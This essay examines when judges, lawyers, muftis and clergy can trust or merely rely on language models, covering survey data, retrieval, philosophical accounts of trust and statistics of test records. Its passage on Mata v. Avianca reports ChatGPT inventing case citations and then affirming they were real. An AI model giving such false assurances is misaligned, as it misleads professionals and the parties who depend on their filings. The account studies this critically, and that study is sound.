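# Epistemic Trust in AI Systems for Legal and Religious Reasoning

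## Legal and religious reasoning, and how scholars use AI for it

Legal reasoning means working out what the law requires in a particular case from sources that a legal system recognises as authoritative. Islamic and Jewish jurists similarly use religious sources to work out what God's law requires of a believer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, judges, lawyers, muftis and clergy have begun to put such questions to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text to produce text. Some use general public chatbots, and others use research products made for their profession. Whether a scholar is justified in believing the answer depends partly on the kind of reasoning the question requires and partly on how the software produces its output.

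### What judges and jurists have in common

Law students often learn to divide a legal problem into four steps: state the issue, find the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and draw the conclusion. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) use this scheme to sort the difficulties AI faces in judging cases. They add that real argument is far more complicated, and that the scheme has no separate step for establishing the facts.

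Finding the rule is hard because the authorities have different ranks. A constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute over a decree. A special law, such as a consumer protection act, displaces the general law of trade for the people it covers. Laws also change, so the judge normally needs the version in force when the events took place.

Earlier judgments, or precedents, also differ in rank. A court must follow a binding precedent, usually because a higher court in the same system decided it. It may follow a persuasive precedent, such as a foreign judgment, if it finds the reasoning good. Even in a binding judgment, later courts must follow only the reasoning needed for the result (the *ratio decidendi*), not remarks made in passing. Courts in continental Europe have no formal rule of binding precedent, though a consistent line of decisions from their superior courts is highly persuasive.

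Linna and Linna point out that a judge also has to decide a case even when the law is unclear, and owes the parties reasons that they, an appeal court and the public can examine.

Islamic law has broadly the same structure. Its jurists start from the Quran and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did and tacitly approved, and they grade a report partly by its isnad, the chain of named people who passed it on. The rulings they derive make up fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence. *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, a review of 160 papers by Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, defines fiqh as the human understanding of divine law. Because that understanding is human, jurists can be wrong and can differ.

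Ijtihad is deriving a ruling from the sources by one's own reasoning, and it takes long training. Taqlid is following a qualified jurist's ruling without working through the evidence oneself, and it is how most Muslims arrive at most of the rulings they follow. They often do this within a school of law (*madhhab*), an established tradition with its own methods and rulings. There are four main Sunni schools, and Shia Muslims have their own. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, stresses that jurists expect principled disagreement between the schools and do not consider it a failure of knowledge. Two muftis can therefore give different answers to the same question while both doing their work properly.

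A mufti is a jurist qualified to answer questions of Islamic law, and the answer is called a fatwa. Unlike a court's judgment, a fatwa is not binding. Nazirudin (2025), the Mufti of Singapore, says in *Speech by Mufti Dr Nazirudin Mohd Nasir at Fatwa Lab Symposium* that fatwas are still instructive and are harder to dismiss than any other informed opinion. In that respect, a fatwa resembles a persuasive precedent. Classical scholars also set conditions for who may issue one. Among the conditions that al-Sharif (2026) lists in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article published by Jordan's fatwa department, are a deep understanding of the sacred texts, knowledge of contemporary life and custom, the ability to bear responsibility for the ruling, and piety, which is not required of common-law judges.

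The closest Jewish equivalent to a fatwa is a psak, a ruling on halakha (Jewish religious law). A *posek*, a rabbi with the necessary learning, gives a psak when earlier authorities are inconclusive or there is no clear precedent. The written answers form a large literature known as responsa. Orthodox Jews who ask a posek a question generally treat his answer as binding on them, so a psak is closer to a court judgment than a fatwa is.

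A short answer that Jordan's fatwa department publishes alongside al-Sharif's article illustrates the method. The question is about ablution, the washing that precedes prayer, when there is hard-to-remove adhesive on the hand. The department cites al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, who wrote that wax, dough or henna on a limb invalidates the washing if it keeps water from the skin, but that a trace of colour does not. The passage does not mention glue, but the department applies it to glue because the same reason holds, that water has to reach the skin. It leaves the questioner to determine whether this particular adhesive forms a barrier. The answer is only a few lines long, but it depends on an authority, a reason for extending that authority and a fact about the case, and a mistake about any of them would undermine it.

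### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM produces text by repeating one operation. The software splits the question into small units, roughly words and pieces of words. It then computes, for every unit in its vocabulary, the probability that this unit comes next, selects one, adds it to the text and computes again. If the answer consists of units w₁ to wₙ and the question is q, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

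P(answer | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Developers set the numbers inside the model by training it on a very large collection of text until it gives high probability to the words that come next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Many newer models first generate a long stretch of working text, which also affects the final answer.

The product above is the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the claim is true. The two often go together because true statements about well-known law are common in the training text. A model working alone doesn't look anything up. It generates case names and verse numbers the same way it generates the words around them, so it can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that no court decided.

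Retrieval-augmented generation changes the input to this operation. The developer divides a collection of documents, such as statutes and judgments or the Quran and the hadith collections, into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index for passages that share its words or are close to it in meaning, and adds the best matches to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates an answer from both, usually with references to the passages, which the user can open and read. But the search may miss the controlling passage, and the model may misstate a passage that the search found.

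The collection of texts that a tool searches matters as much as how it searches them, because the developer who chooses the collection settles some questions of authority before anyone uses the tool. Among the products Ahmad describes, WisQu draws on Shia jurisprudence, and the chatbot of the UAE Fatwa Council, a state body, uses a fixed set of approved material.

Multi-step research tools, which vendors often sell as "deep research", search repeatedly. The model generates a query, the software runs it and adds the results to the input, and the model uses them to generate the next query, until it produces a report. Some designs divide the work among several models. Linna and Linna sketch one for a cross-border dispute, in which one agent finds the court with jurisdiction, another finds the applicable law and a third reviews the result. Repeated searching can find a source that a single search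 would miss. It helps less with interpretation because, as Linna and Linna observe, such a system still depends on each agent reading ambiguous and interlocking rules correctly.

### Four tasks that call for different grounds of trust

Using AI for legal research covers several activities, and a reason to trust the software with one may not apply to another.

*Finding sources* is the easiest use to check for false or irrelevant results, because a scholar can open each case or hadith in the list and see whether it exists and bears on the question. Omissions are harder to detect because the list doesn't show what is missing. To believe that a search is complete, the scholar needs to know what the collection contains and how well the tool searches it.

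When AI is used for *summarising sources*, anyone competent can check the summary against the text, but this takes the time that the summary was meant to save. The likely mistakes are subtler than made-up content, such as presenting a passing remark as the basis of the decision or leaving out a condition on which the ruling depends.

When an AI system is *applying sources to a case*, a scholar has no text to check the output against. The task requires identifying the relevant facts, deciding whether an exception covers them, and choosing between conflicting authorities. A scholar who accepts the result needs either reasons they can assess or strong evidence that the system handles cases of this kind well.

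A judge or mufti who issues a ruling exercises an office and answers for the outcome, so even perfect accuracy would not qualify a machine to issue one. Al-Sharif lets a mufti use AI to gather opinions, index evidence and archive earlier fatwas, but forbids him to delegate the fatwa itself or to relay a ruling whose context and effect he does not understand. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that the advisory committee on AI in the New York state courts came to a similar position for judges, who may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

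The boundaries are less firm in practice. Al-Sharif also lets AI help define the point in dispute, and a jurist who accepts that definition has accepted much of the reasoning that follows from it. Choosing which five cases to list first has some of the same effect.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research function of Westlaw, a legal database, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

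These figures are less reliable than they look. When asked about a list of tools, 38.4% of judges answered "never" for every tool, but 51% said in answer to a later, general question that they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen judges answered "no" to the general question but reported at least occasional use of a named tool. The researchers suggest that this was due to oversight or very infrequent use. Some judges may also not think of a search function inside Westlaw as AI. Judges interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply, or less willing to admit to what they do. Only six appeal judges responded.

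The pattern across tasks is clearer:

| What the judges used AI for | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Judges use AI much less for tasks closer to the ruling. The last line of the table represents two judges. One respondent described AI as a tool "like a treatise", for use before legal research begins, and another asked it broad questions to help find the right precedent. Both use it to find sources that they can then read. The judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with legal research at 39.8%, though several did not know what their staff did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 20.4% formally prohibited it.

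Practising lawyers appear to be adopting AI faster. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. The two surveys measure different things, so the difference between 26% and 40% doesn't show how much use grew. Williams also reports a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged by detection software as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

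The evidence on how muftis use AI consists mostly of what institutions build and permit, which does not show how many muftis consult a chatbot or how often. Singapore's Islamic Religious Council has adapted an LLM, called IftaSG, to speed up and deepen research for fatwas. MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, states that religious scholars keep oversight of the final rulings. Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa authority, has forbidden relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran. Dar al-Ifta has also held an international conference on training competent muftis in the age of AI. The closing statement, in its *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*,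 calls for muftis with both deep scholarship and advanced technological skills.

Many products are available to the general public. Ahmad compares seventeen Islamic chatbots and related tools, ranging from open-source projects that cite the Quran and hadith to services such as IslamicGPT that disclose nothing about their sources. Some offer help with study, while others give answers in the style of a fatwa. The comparison does not show how much people use these tools, but individual accounts suggest why people turn to AI. In Hyphen's *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), a hospital administrator in Leeds said that in most cases he would ask ChatGPT, because it was quicker and he did not want to "pester a shaikh or an imam".

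Surveys of American Christians show a gap between clergy and laity in their trust in AI. Protestant pastors, like jurists, are responsible for what they teach from a body of texts. Barna's *New Research*, based on a December 2025 survey of 442 Protestant pastors and produced with the faith-technology company Gloo, found that only 13% did not use AI at all. Some 36% used it to research biblical or theological topics and 24% to write or edit sermons, while 71% described themselves as cautious. Among US adults, according to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), one in three consider AI's spiritual guidance at least as trustworthy as a pastor's. Pastors trust AI far less than practising Christians do, including with spiritual growth, yet most pastors use it. Figures on use therefore measure reliance on AI but do not show whether its users trust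 it.

### The question for a trained scholar

A trained scholar and a lay user have different grounds for believing an AI answer about what a law or a religious tradition requires. A person without training cannot easily tell a sound fatwa from a fluent imitation, and has to rely on outward signs such as the name of an institution or the presence of citations. A judge or a mufti can read the sources, notice that an exception is missing and recognise an argument that no competent colleague would make.

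That ability gives scholars grounds that lay users lack. It also means others may demand more of them, since a litigant or a believer will act on what the scholar concludes. But the ability has limits. A judge who needs a point of foreign law, or a Hanafi mufti who needs the Maliki position, is for the moment not much better placed than an educated outsider, and quick answers are most useful on such questions.

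Scholars can trust an answer itself, accepting that particular claim on evidence about it, such as the text of the statute it cites. They can also trust the process that produced the answer, which means accepting its results because of how the process works or how it has performed, without separate evidence for each one.

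## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

In everyday speech, people trust colleagues, bridges and weather forecasts. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, so that a judge or a mufti can rely on a language model but cannot trust it, however accurate it is. *Reliance* here means basing one's actions or reasoning on a source's output, whatever one's attitude to the source. *Epistemic trust* means accepting what a source says because one takes it to be competent and, on some accounts, answerable for what it says.

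The distinction between trusting an AI system and only relying on it matters outside philosophy only if scholars need more than reliance. The argument that they do starts from the fact that scholars accept much of what other people tell them without being able to check it.

### Why trust seems to need a responsible agent

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. A lawyer whose database goes offline on the morning of a hearing has had bad luck, but one whose junior colleague made up a case has a grievance. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, summarise Baier's view as saying that a reliable person keeps commitments, while a trustworthy person keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever is depending on them.

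Philosophers disagree about how much moral weight the word "trust" should carry. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, places their accounts on a scale from "thick" to "thin". On a thick account, trust has a moral or emotional component, and it makes sense to trust only an agent who can take responsibility. On Philip Nickel's thin account, to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, so people can trust machines. The dispute is partly about how to define the word, but it leaves open whether scholars need thick trust for anything they do.

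In two papers published in 1985 and 1991, John Hardwig argued that scientists trust one another. Research teams divide the work, so often no single member could vouch for the whole result. Each has to accept what the others report and assume they are honest as well as skilled. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". He also argued that one person may accept a claim on another's authority, and that person on a third's, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

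Lawyers and jurists depend on each other in much the same way. A judge who needs a point of foreign law may hear an expert on it, and a Hanafi mufti can ask a Maliki colleague. Hadith scholars made the moral side explicit centuries ago by asking whether each transmitter in an isnad was upright as well as accurate, since a man with an excellent memory could still lie.

Small choices require honesty too. Following Torsten Wilholt, Koskinen argues that researchers constantly weigh one risk of error against another, and that their colleagues have to trust them to do so acceptably. A court clerk makes this kind of choice when leaving out a borderline precedent to save the judge time.

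### Koskinen's case that reliance on opaque AI is blind

Scientists have long used instruments they do not understand. On Koskinen's reading of the literature, this was acceptable because somebody else did understand them. A person crossing a bridge trusts the engineers, and a biologist using a microscope trusts the people who built it, who know how it works and can answer for it.

Koskinen argues that machine learning removes the person who could take responsibility for a result. She uses Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a process is *essentially opaque* to someone if their nature prevents them from ever knowing everything about it that bears on whether its results are sound. A judge who doesn't know how a breath-alcohol meter works can find out, but no human being, including the developers, can follow the computations of a large trained model well enough to account for its outputs.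 So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for those outputs, or for the value judgements that training may have built in. Koskinen calls such software a "quasi-agent" and scientists' reliance on it blind, because they now depend on it as they used to depend only on accountable people.

Koskinen considers treating the scholar and the software as a single "extended" agent, with the human accountable for it. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept such agents if the human is in a position to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen objects that users of opaque software often are not. Computer scientists once designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A user will notice if a seagull is labeled a toaster, but not if the classifier makes an equally bad mistake that looks plausible. Similarly, a legal citation to a court that doesn't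 exist is easy to notice, but a steady tendency to underrate one line of authority would be much harder to see.

Andy Clark drops the demand for monitoring, since people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science requires researchers to justify a claim with public grounds that others can examine, and does not accept what happens in a researcher's head as a justification. These grounds need not resemble the thinking that led to the idea. A claim from an opaque model may have no such independent grounds. She grants that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests a hypothesis that researchers then justify by other means.

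This concession matters more in legal and religious reasoning than in Koskinen's own field, because legal and religious scholars can very often establish a point without relying on the model. If a model suggests that a consumer statute displaces the general rule, the judge can confirm this from the statute and the case law, and need not mention the model. Koskinen's argument has little force in such cases, but it still applies where the output is the only evidence, as when a judge accepts a model's statement that no contrary authority exists, or a mufti repeats a model's account of another school's position without checking that school's books.

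### Replies to the argument

Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that people can take full responsibility for an opaque AI model without fully understanding it. He also argues that much AI-based science can do without such models. He thinks requiring complete understanding would set the bar too high and let developers disown their products. Researchers earn trust by following the norms of their institutions, without having to make their minds transparent.

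Peters is convincing about liability, since drug companies are held responsible for medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A vendor that promises to pay for its software's mistakes has a motive to reduce them. That is of some value to a judge, but it doesn't help the judge tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the structure of proteins, even if nobody understands how it works internally. They can do so if experiments have convincingly established its reliability for the task at hand and if they can trust the researchers who evaluated it. Trust of Baier's kind still has a role on this account, but it is placed in the people who test the system. The account is harder to apply to law. A laboratory can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one,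 but people testing a system's answer on a disputed point of law or fiqh can compare it only with the opinions of other jurists.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. But he argues that their justification fits none of the familiar kinds.

Radiation causes a Geiger counter's reading, because a radioactive particle passing through the gas in the tube sets off a cascade of electrons. That physical link justifies belief in the instrument even if its users cannot explain it. Seventeenth-century astronomers likewise relied on telescopes without knowing why lenses magnify. No comparable link connects a statute to a model's answer about it, and even when a search has put the statute into the model's input, no law of nature determines the answer.

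Computer simulations are reliable because their designers know the mathematical principles that the program carries out and the conditions under which those principles hold. In theory, a person could do the calculation by hand. Researchers also know the arithmetic in a trained network, but they do not know which general rules, if any, that arithmetic follows, and therefore do not know when it will fail.

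A physicist who cannot follow a mathematician's proof may still have good reasons to believe the theorem, such as the mathematician's reputation and the proof's peer review. These are good reasons only because they indicate that a sound proof exists and that somebody competent could check it. Even if a deep learning model has reasons, as Duede supposes for the sake of argument, nobody can evaluate them, so a scientist who defers to the model is not in the physicist's position. He concludes that justified reliance on AI belongs to a new category, which philosophers still have to describe.

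Duede was writing about systems that classify and predict, whereas a language model also produces an argument for its answer. A competent reader can assess that argument whether or not it reflects how the model reached the answer, just as a judge can assess an unsigned brief. Duede's objection therefore applies most strongly when readers cannot assess the argument, which is when they most want an expert.

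In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a stricter view. They argue that telling somebody something is an action for which the speaker must answer. Machines cannot answer for anything, so their "assertions" justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong a claim about evidence, since a smoke alarm justifies leaving the building even if nobody has vouched for that particular alarm, and the output of a well-tested model can be evidence in the same way. The argument is more plausible when applied to testimony. If nobody accepts responsibility for the output, nobody has yet told the judge anything, and a judge who repeats it in a judgment is the first person to assert it.

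### Accounts on which AI can be trustworthy

Simion and Kelp think the accounts based on goodwill or good character are too centred on human beings. They argue that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer does not depend on whether the car has a will.

They also reject Katherine Hawley's account, on which being trustworthy means avoiding commitments one does not fulfil. An AI system could meet this standard by making no commitments, but a self-driving car that never committed to driving anyone anywhere would not be trustworthy. The same point applies to chatbots that answer legal questions at length under a notice that nothing they produce is legal advice. The vendor avoids breaking a promise by not making one, but this gives the user no reason to believe the answers.

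On their own proposal, a system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. The closer a system comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. The context determines which tasks count and how close a system must come to be called trustworthy, so a tool might be trustworthy for researching a student's essay but not for research in an appeal court.

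An artefact gets its obligations from its functions. Its *design function* comes from what the designer intended. It may also have an *etiological function*, which comes from its history. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well and this benefited people, which is part of why knives still exist. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological function prevails. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose designers left out the ability to recognise simple tumours. It works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because diagnostic systems exist to find tumours. They use the same reasoning to work out which virtues a given system needs. A credit-scoring system should be able to explain its scores, since an applicant needs to know why the bank refused a mortgage. A diagnostic system may have no obligation to give patients an explanation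 they could not follow.

On this account, a legal research tool that omits overruling decisions is untrustworthy even if the vendor never promised to include them. The account works less well for a religious chatbot. If the chatbot survives because its users enjoy quick and agreeable answers, then agreeableness is the benefit that explains its survival, and a version that flattered its users more would come closer to meeting its obligations. To avoid this result, Simion and Kelp would need to say which benefits count, and a history of success does not determine that.

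*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to their paper, argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy conduct by the other agents involved. Courts and fatwa bodies already treat sources that have no mind or goodwill this way. Lawyers cite an official law report because a public body has taken responsibility for the text. An institution can give a database or a chatbot some standing on similar terms, as the UAE Fatwa Council does when it restricts its chatbot to approved material. But the approval extends to the chatbot's wording only if someone at the institution has also tested what the chatbot does with that material, or reads its answers.

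### Three conditions for warranted reliance

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set aside whether software can have intentions or moral agency and ask when a particular user is warranted in relying on a particular output. They define a system as epistemically trustworthy when it gives that user adequate grounds to rely on the output, verify it, contest it or hold back. Philosophers expect a good witness to be competent and attentive to the listener's needs, and the paper's three conditions apply those expectations to software. All three assume that the system is reasonably accurate.

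*Epistemic humility* means that users can see the limits of the system's competence when they are deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer is not enough. The warning has to tell users what to do about the limit, and the system has to maintain it when questioned further. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate this with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US court in 2023 sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave no warning when it produced the cases, and when one of the lawyers asked whether they were real, it said they were. A warning in the first answer would not have prevented this if the system had dropped it at the follow-up question.

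*Epistemic access* means that the user can in practice see what evidence supports a claim, find out why the system selected that evidence, and challenge or correct the result. A citation alone does not provide this access, because the cited case may be real and still not support the claim. Checking whether it does can take substantial legal work.

*Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues cite a medical benchmark that presented 22 clinical cases in two versions with the same medical facts, one written as a patient's question and the other as a physician's. Across the five models tested, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In the example that prompted the benchmark, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with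 the same problem received only a generic referral.

Karnatak and colleagues call the conditions "non-fungible", meaning that doing very well on one cannot make up for falling short on another. A chatbot might admit uncertainty and link every claim to a text but still present the rulings of one school as the whole of Islamic law, and more links would not correct that. Karnatak and colleagues also warn of *misinformed deference*, in which a careful user attends to signals of reliability unrelated to competence.

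Many muftis would approve of a chatbot that gives a scholar the full range of opinions but tells a layperson to consult a mufti, since a layperson may mistake a general rule for a ruling on his own case. Treating the two differently because of their status is in tension with the demand for equal treatment. Karnatak and colleagues accept such differences if they are explicit and justified, so a developer could satisfy both sides by stating openly what the chatbot withholds and why.

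Their framework offers principles but no scale, and they leave the thresholds to be set for each context. It also does not answer Koskinen on her own terms, because a system could meet all three conditions with no responsible person behind it. The framework describes when reliance is well founded and calls that trustworthiness. In *Mata*, the court sanctioned the lawyers and the firm responsible for the filing, without asking whether ChatGPT was trustworthy in any sense.

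### What religious law requires of the person who rules

Islamic jurists have a much older version of the argument from responsibility. Al-Sharif's conditions for a mufti, which include piety and the ability to bear responsibility for the ruling, follow a classical pattern. Al-Nawawi required the mufti to be a sane adult Muslim, trustworthy, free of grave sin, and sound in legal judgement. A woman, a slave or a blind person could qualify, as could a mute person who was able to write. The title of Ibn al-Qayyim's fourteenth-century work on the subject presents it as advice to those who sign on behalf of the Lord of the worlds. On this view, a mufti who signs falsely commits a sin as well as a mistake, whereas software cannot sin or fear the consequences of sinning.

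Institutions today apply this outlook to AI with varying strictness. Al-Sharif and Singapore's religious council both accept AI as a research aid, provided a scholar makes the ruling. Dar al-Ifta bans relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran, but the ban does not stop a trained interpreter from consulting AI alongside other sources.

An old reason for special caution about the Quran is a saying recorded by al-Tirmidhi, a ninth-century compiler of hadith, that whoever speaks about the Quran from mere opinion has done wrong even if they turn out to be right. Under this saying, the fault lies in how the person reached the interpretation. Al-Tirmidhi notes that some scholars questioned one of the saying's transmitters.

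Judaism has no central authority that could rule on AI for all Jews, but its classical texts say a lot about who may decide the law. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, required the judges of even the smallest court to have wisdom, humility, fear of God, a loathing of money, a love of truth, the affection of the public and a good reputation. The Talmud also discusses reciters, who can be compared to language models. Rabbinic academies employed these men, who had memorised great quantities of legal tradition, and the rabbis relied on them for the wording of the law but did not let them apply it. A passage in the tractate Sotah accuses reciters of destroying the world when they issue rulings from the texts they recite, and adds that a reciter does not know what he is saying.

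The fullest Catholic statement is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued in January 2025 by two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education. It holds that a human being is a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences, and that a machine is not. Its discussion of education also warns that AI programs have supplied biased or fabricated information. Better engineering could eventually resolve the objection about fabrication, but not the one about moral agency.

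### A correct answer and a valid ruling

Much of the discussion of AI and fatwas conflates the claim that a machine cannot issue a valid ruling with the claim that nobody should believe its statements about the law. The reasons people give for one often do little to support the other.

| Reason | Does it show that a machine cannot issue a valid ruling? | Does it show that its statement about the law should not be believed? |
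|---|---|---|
| It holds no office and nobody has authorised it | Yes | No |
| It cannot be pious or answer before God | Yes, where the law requires this of the person who rules | Only so far as piety is a sign of care and honesty |
| Nobody can punish or blame it | Yes, where the office requires someone who answers for the result | Weakly, since it has no fear of punishment to keep it careful |
| It invents sources or misses exceptions | No, since qualified people also make mistakes | Yes, in proportion to how often it happens |
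| It does not know the questioner's circumstances | Yes, where the ruling depends on them | Yes for advice on the case, no for a statement of the general rule |
| Nobody can inspect how it reached the answer | Yes, where the ruling must rest on the issuer's own reasoning | Only where nothing else supports the answer |

Islamic law distinguishes whether a person is qualified to issue a fatwa from whether his conclusion is correct. Al-Nawawi reports that jurists agree that the fatwa of a man known for grave sin is not valid. He adds that when a question arises in that man's own life, he must act on his own ijtihad. The same reasoning that guides his own obedience to God has no standing as a fatwa for others, because his sins disqualify him from issuing one.

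Piety is also evidence that an answer is honest. A person who asks a stranger for a fatwa usually cannot check the answer, but the stranger's uprightness is a reason to think he has not distorted it for money or favour. The speaker's character matters less the more the listener can check. A mufti who can open al-Nawawi's book and read the passage about wax needs no assurance about the character of whoever pointed him to it. A famous hadith in al-Bukhari's collection gives an extreme case. A thief, caught stealing from the charity stores, tells the Companion Abu Hurayra that reciting a certain verse at bedtime will protect him. The Prophet replies that the thief, who was Satan, had told the truth although he was a liar. Abu Hurayra could believe the claim because the Prophet had confirmed it.

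Under al-Nawawi's conditions, a non-Muslim professor of Islamic law cannot give a fatwa, but her account of Maliki doctrine may still be the best in print, and a mufti can learn from it. The Catholic Code of Canon Law similarly reserves authentic interpretation of a law, which is binding, to the legislator and anyone authorized by the legislator. Canon lawyers still publish commentaries, and church courts consult them.

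In a story in the Talmud's tractate Bava Metzia, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a certain oven can become ritually impure. A voice from heaven declares that he is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. The rabbis deny the voice any authority to decide the law, though they do not accuse it of error and no source could be better informed. If even a perfect source can be excluded from ruling, the exclusion of AI from issuing a psak does not depend on AI being unreliable. The exclusion is also no reason to avoid reading what AI produces.

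### Whether only a person can judge in court

The claim that only a human can decide a court case may concern legal authority as well as the ability to decide correctly. In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), the US Supreme Court set aside judgments of a federal appeals court because one of the three judges on the panel was not eligible to sit. The other two judges had agreed with him, and the Supreme Court did not consider whether they had got the law right. A litigant is entitled to a decision from the people the law appoints, even if someone else would give the correct answer. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar view in its recitals, which allow AI to support judges but say that the final decision must remain a human one.

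A judge can still believe what a model produces about the law. Judges have always learned law from sources that cannot decide cases, such as treatises, and the judge who likened AI to a treatise was treating it as another such source. The comparison is too generous to AI in one respect, because a treatise, unlike a model's output, has an author with a reputation to lose and has been checked by editors and reviewers.

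The duty to give reasons connects the two claims more closely. A court owes the parties an explanation from someone who has weighed their arguments, so a judge who signs a draft without understanding its reasoning has failed them even if every sentence in it is true. The same goes for a mufti who relays a ruling he does not understand. The fault lies with the judge or the mufti, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

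Some questions have no correct answer until somebody with authority gives one. A statute may allow a sentence of between one and three years. A posek may have a choice between two respectable opinions and take the lenient one because the questioner is poor. A model can list the options and predict what most judges or rabbis would do. Its prediction that judges in this court usually give eighteen months may be accurate and worth knowing, but it is information about other judges, and the judge in this case still has to decide the sentence.

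## What a record of correct answers justifies

A judge who cannot follow a property valuer's method may still believe the valuation, because the valuer's earlier estimates have usually matched the sale prices. A good record is evidence that the next answer is correct, even if nobody understands how the source works or takes responsibility for it. Lawyers can already use this kind of evidence under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, which Williams examines. The opinion allows them to check a tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

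### From past answers to the next one

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot several hundred questions about inheritance and it answers 95% of them correctly. A mufti then asks it another inheritance question. If the mufti knows of nothing that sets this question apart from the test questions, it is reasonable to be 95% confident in the answer before checking it.

A record of correct answers justifies trusting a system's answer to a new question only if the test questions resemble the new one, the system has not changed since the test, and there are agreed right answers to mark its answers against. Weather forecasts meet these conditions fairly well, because tomorrow's rain is much like last month's, forecasters change their methods slowly, and everyone can see whether it rained.

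Hadith critics accounted for changes in a source's reliability. Ata ibn al-Sa'ib, an eighth-century transmitter, became confused in old age, so critics accepted reports from students who had heard him earlier and doubted those from students who heard him later. They could do this because they knew roughly when each student had heard him. Chatbot users often do not know when the underlying model has changed, because a vendor can replace it without telling them.

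### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to if the test was short. Suppose a system has answered n test questions without a mistake, and let p be its true error rate on questions of that kind. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally treat an error rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore the solution of

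(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a record of n correct answers with no errors is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3/n. Sixty correct answers out of 60 still allow an error rate of about 5%, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1%. The Talmud treats an amulet as proven once it has healed three times, and a person may then wear it outdoors on the Sabbath. By the exact formula, three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

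Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error, and a research memo may contain dozens of separate claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 claims is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.26%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take nearly 1,200 test claims without a mistake.

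Real errors are not fully independent. A search that returns the wrong statute can make every claim that relies on it wrong, so errors tend to cluster in fewer answers. When errors cluster, a scholar who finds one false claim in a memo has a reason to distrust the rest, and finding a few correct claims is mildly reassuring. If errors were independent, checking one claim would show nothing about the others.

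### Tests of general chatbots

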